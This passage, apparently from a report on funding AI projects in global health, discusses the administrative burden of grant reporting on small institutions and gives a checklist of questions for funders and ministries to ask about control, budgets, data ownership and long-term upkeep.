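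Paperwork may be the hardest objection to answer. An organisation that leads a project has to account for all the money, so a rule meant to give small institutions more power also adds to their administration. APHRC required quarterly progress and financial reports and capped indirect costs, such as office space and general administration, at 10%, or about £20,000 on a £200,000 award. If an institute has five such grants and its accountant spends five days on each quarterly report, reporting takes 100 working days a year. A large university has a grants office for this work, while a small charity might have one person who also runs the payroll.

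Lead applicants for Wellcome's prize also needed a long-term contract with their institution, or a guarantee of one for the duration of the award, which is hard for an organisation to offer when it relies on one grant after another. Funders could accept a shared report, ask for less detail on small grants and pay the real cost of administration. They could also pay a regional organisation to do some of the administration, as Wellcome did, though applicants then have another gatekeeper to satisfy.

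### A checklist for a draft agreement

A funder or ministry could go through these questions before signing. A ministry that can't get every term it wants might start with the right to change the problem and the cost of upkeep, because both are hard to renegotiate later.

- Who chose the problem, and is there a local document from before the call that ranks it as a priority?
- Can the local lead change the problem or the tool after the first months of fieldwork without losing the grant?
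- May the team spend money on staff, transport or medicines if these would work better than AI?
- Does the local lead control the budget and hiring, or only have the title?
- How much of the money will stay in the country after the team has paid foreign suppliers?
- Who votes on the choice of projects, who can overrule them, and must that person give written reasons?
- Who approves the target variable and the measure of success, and do patients and health workers have a say?
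- Who will own the data and the code, and can the ministry keep the tool running without the funder's own product?
- Who will pay for licences, repairs and staff for at least two years after the grant, and have they agreed in writing?
- How many days a year will reporting take, and does the grant cover them?
- What happens to patients and their records if the funder leaves early?
- Could the ministry refuse this project without losing the funder's other support?
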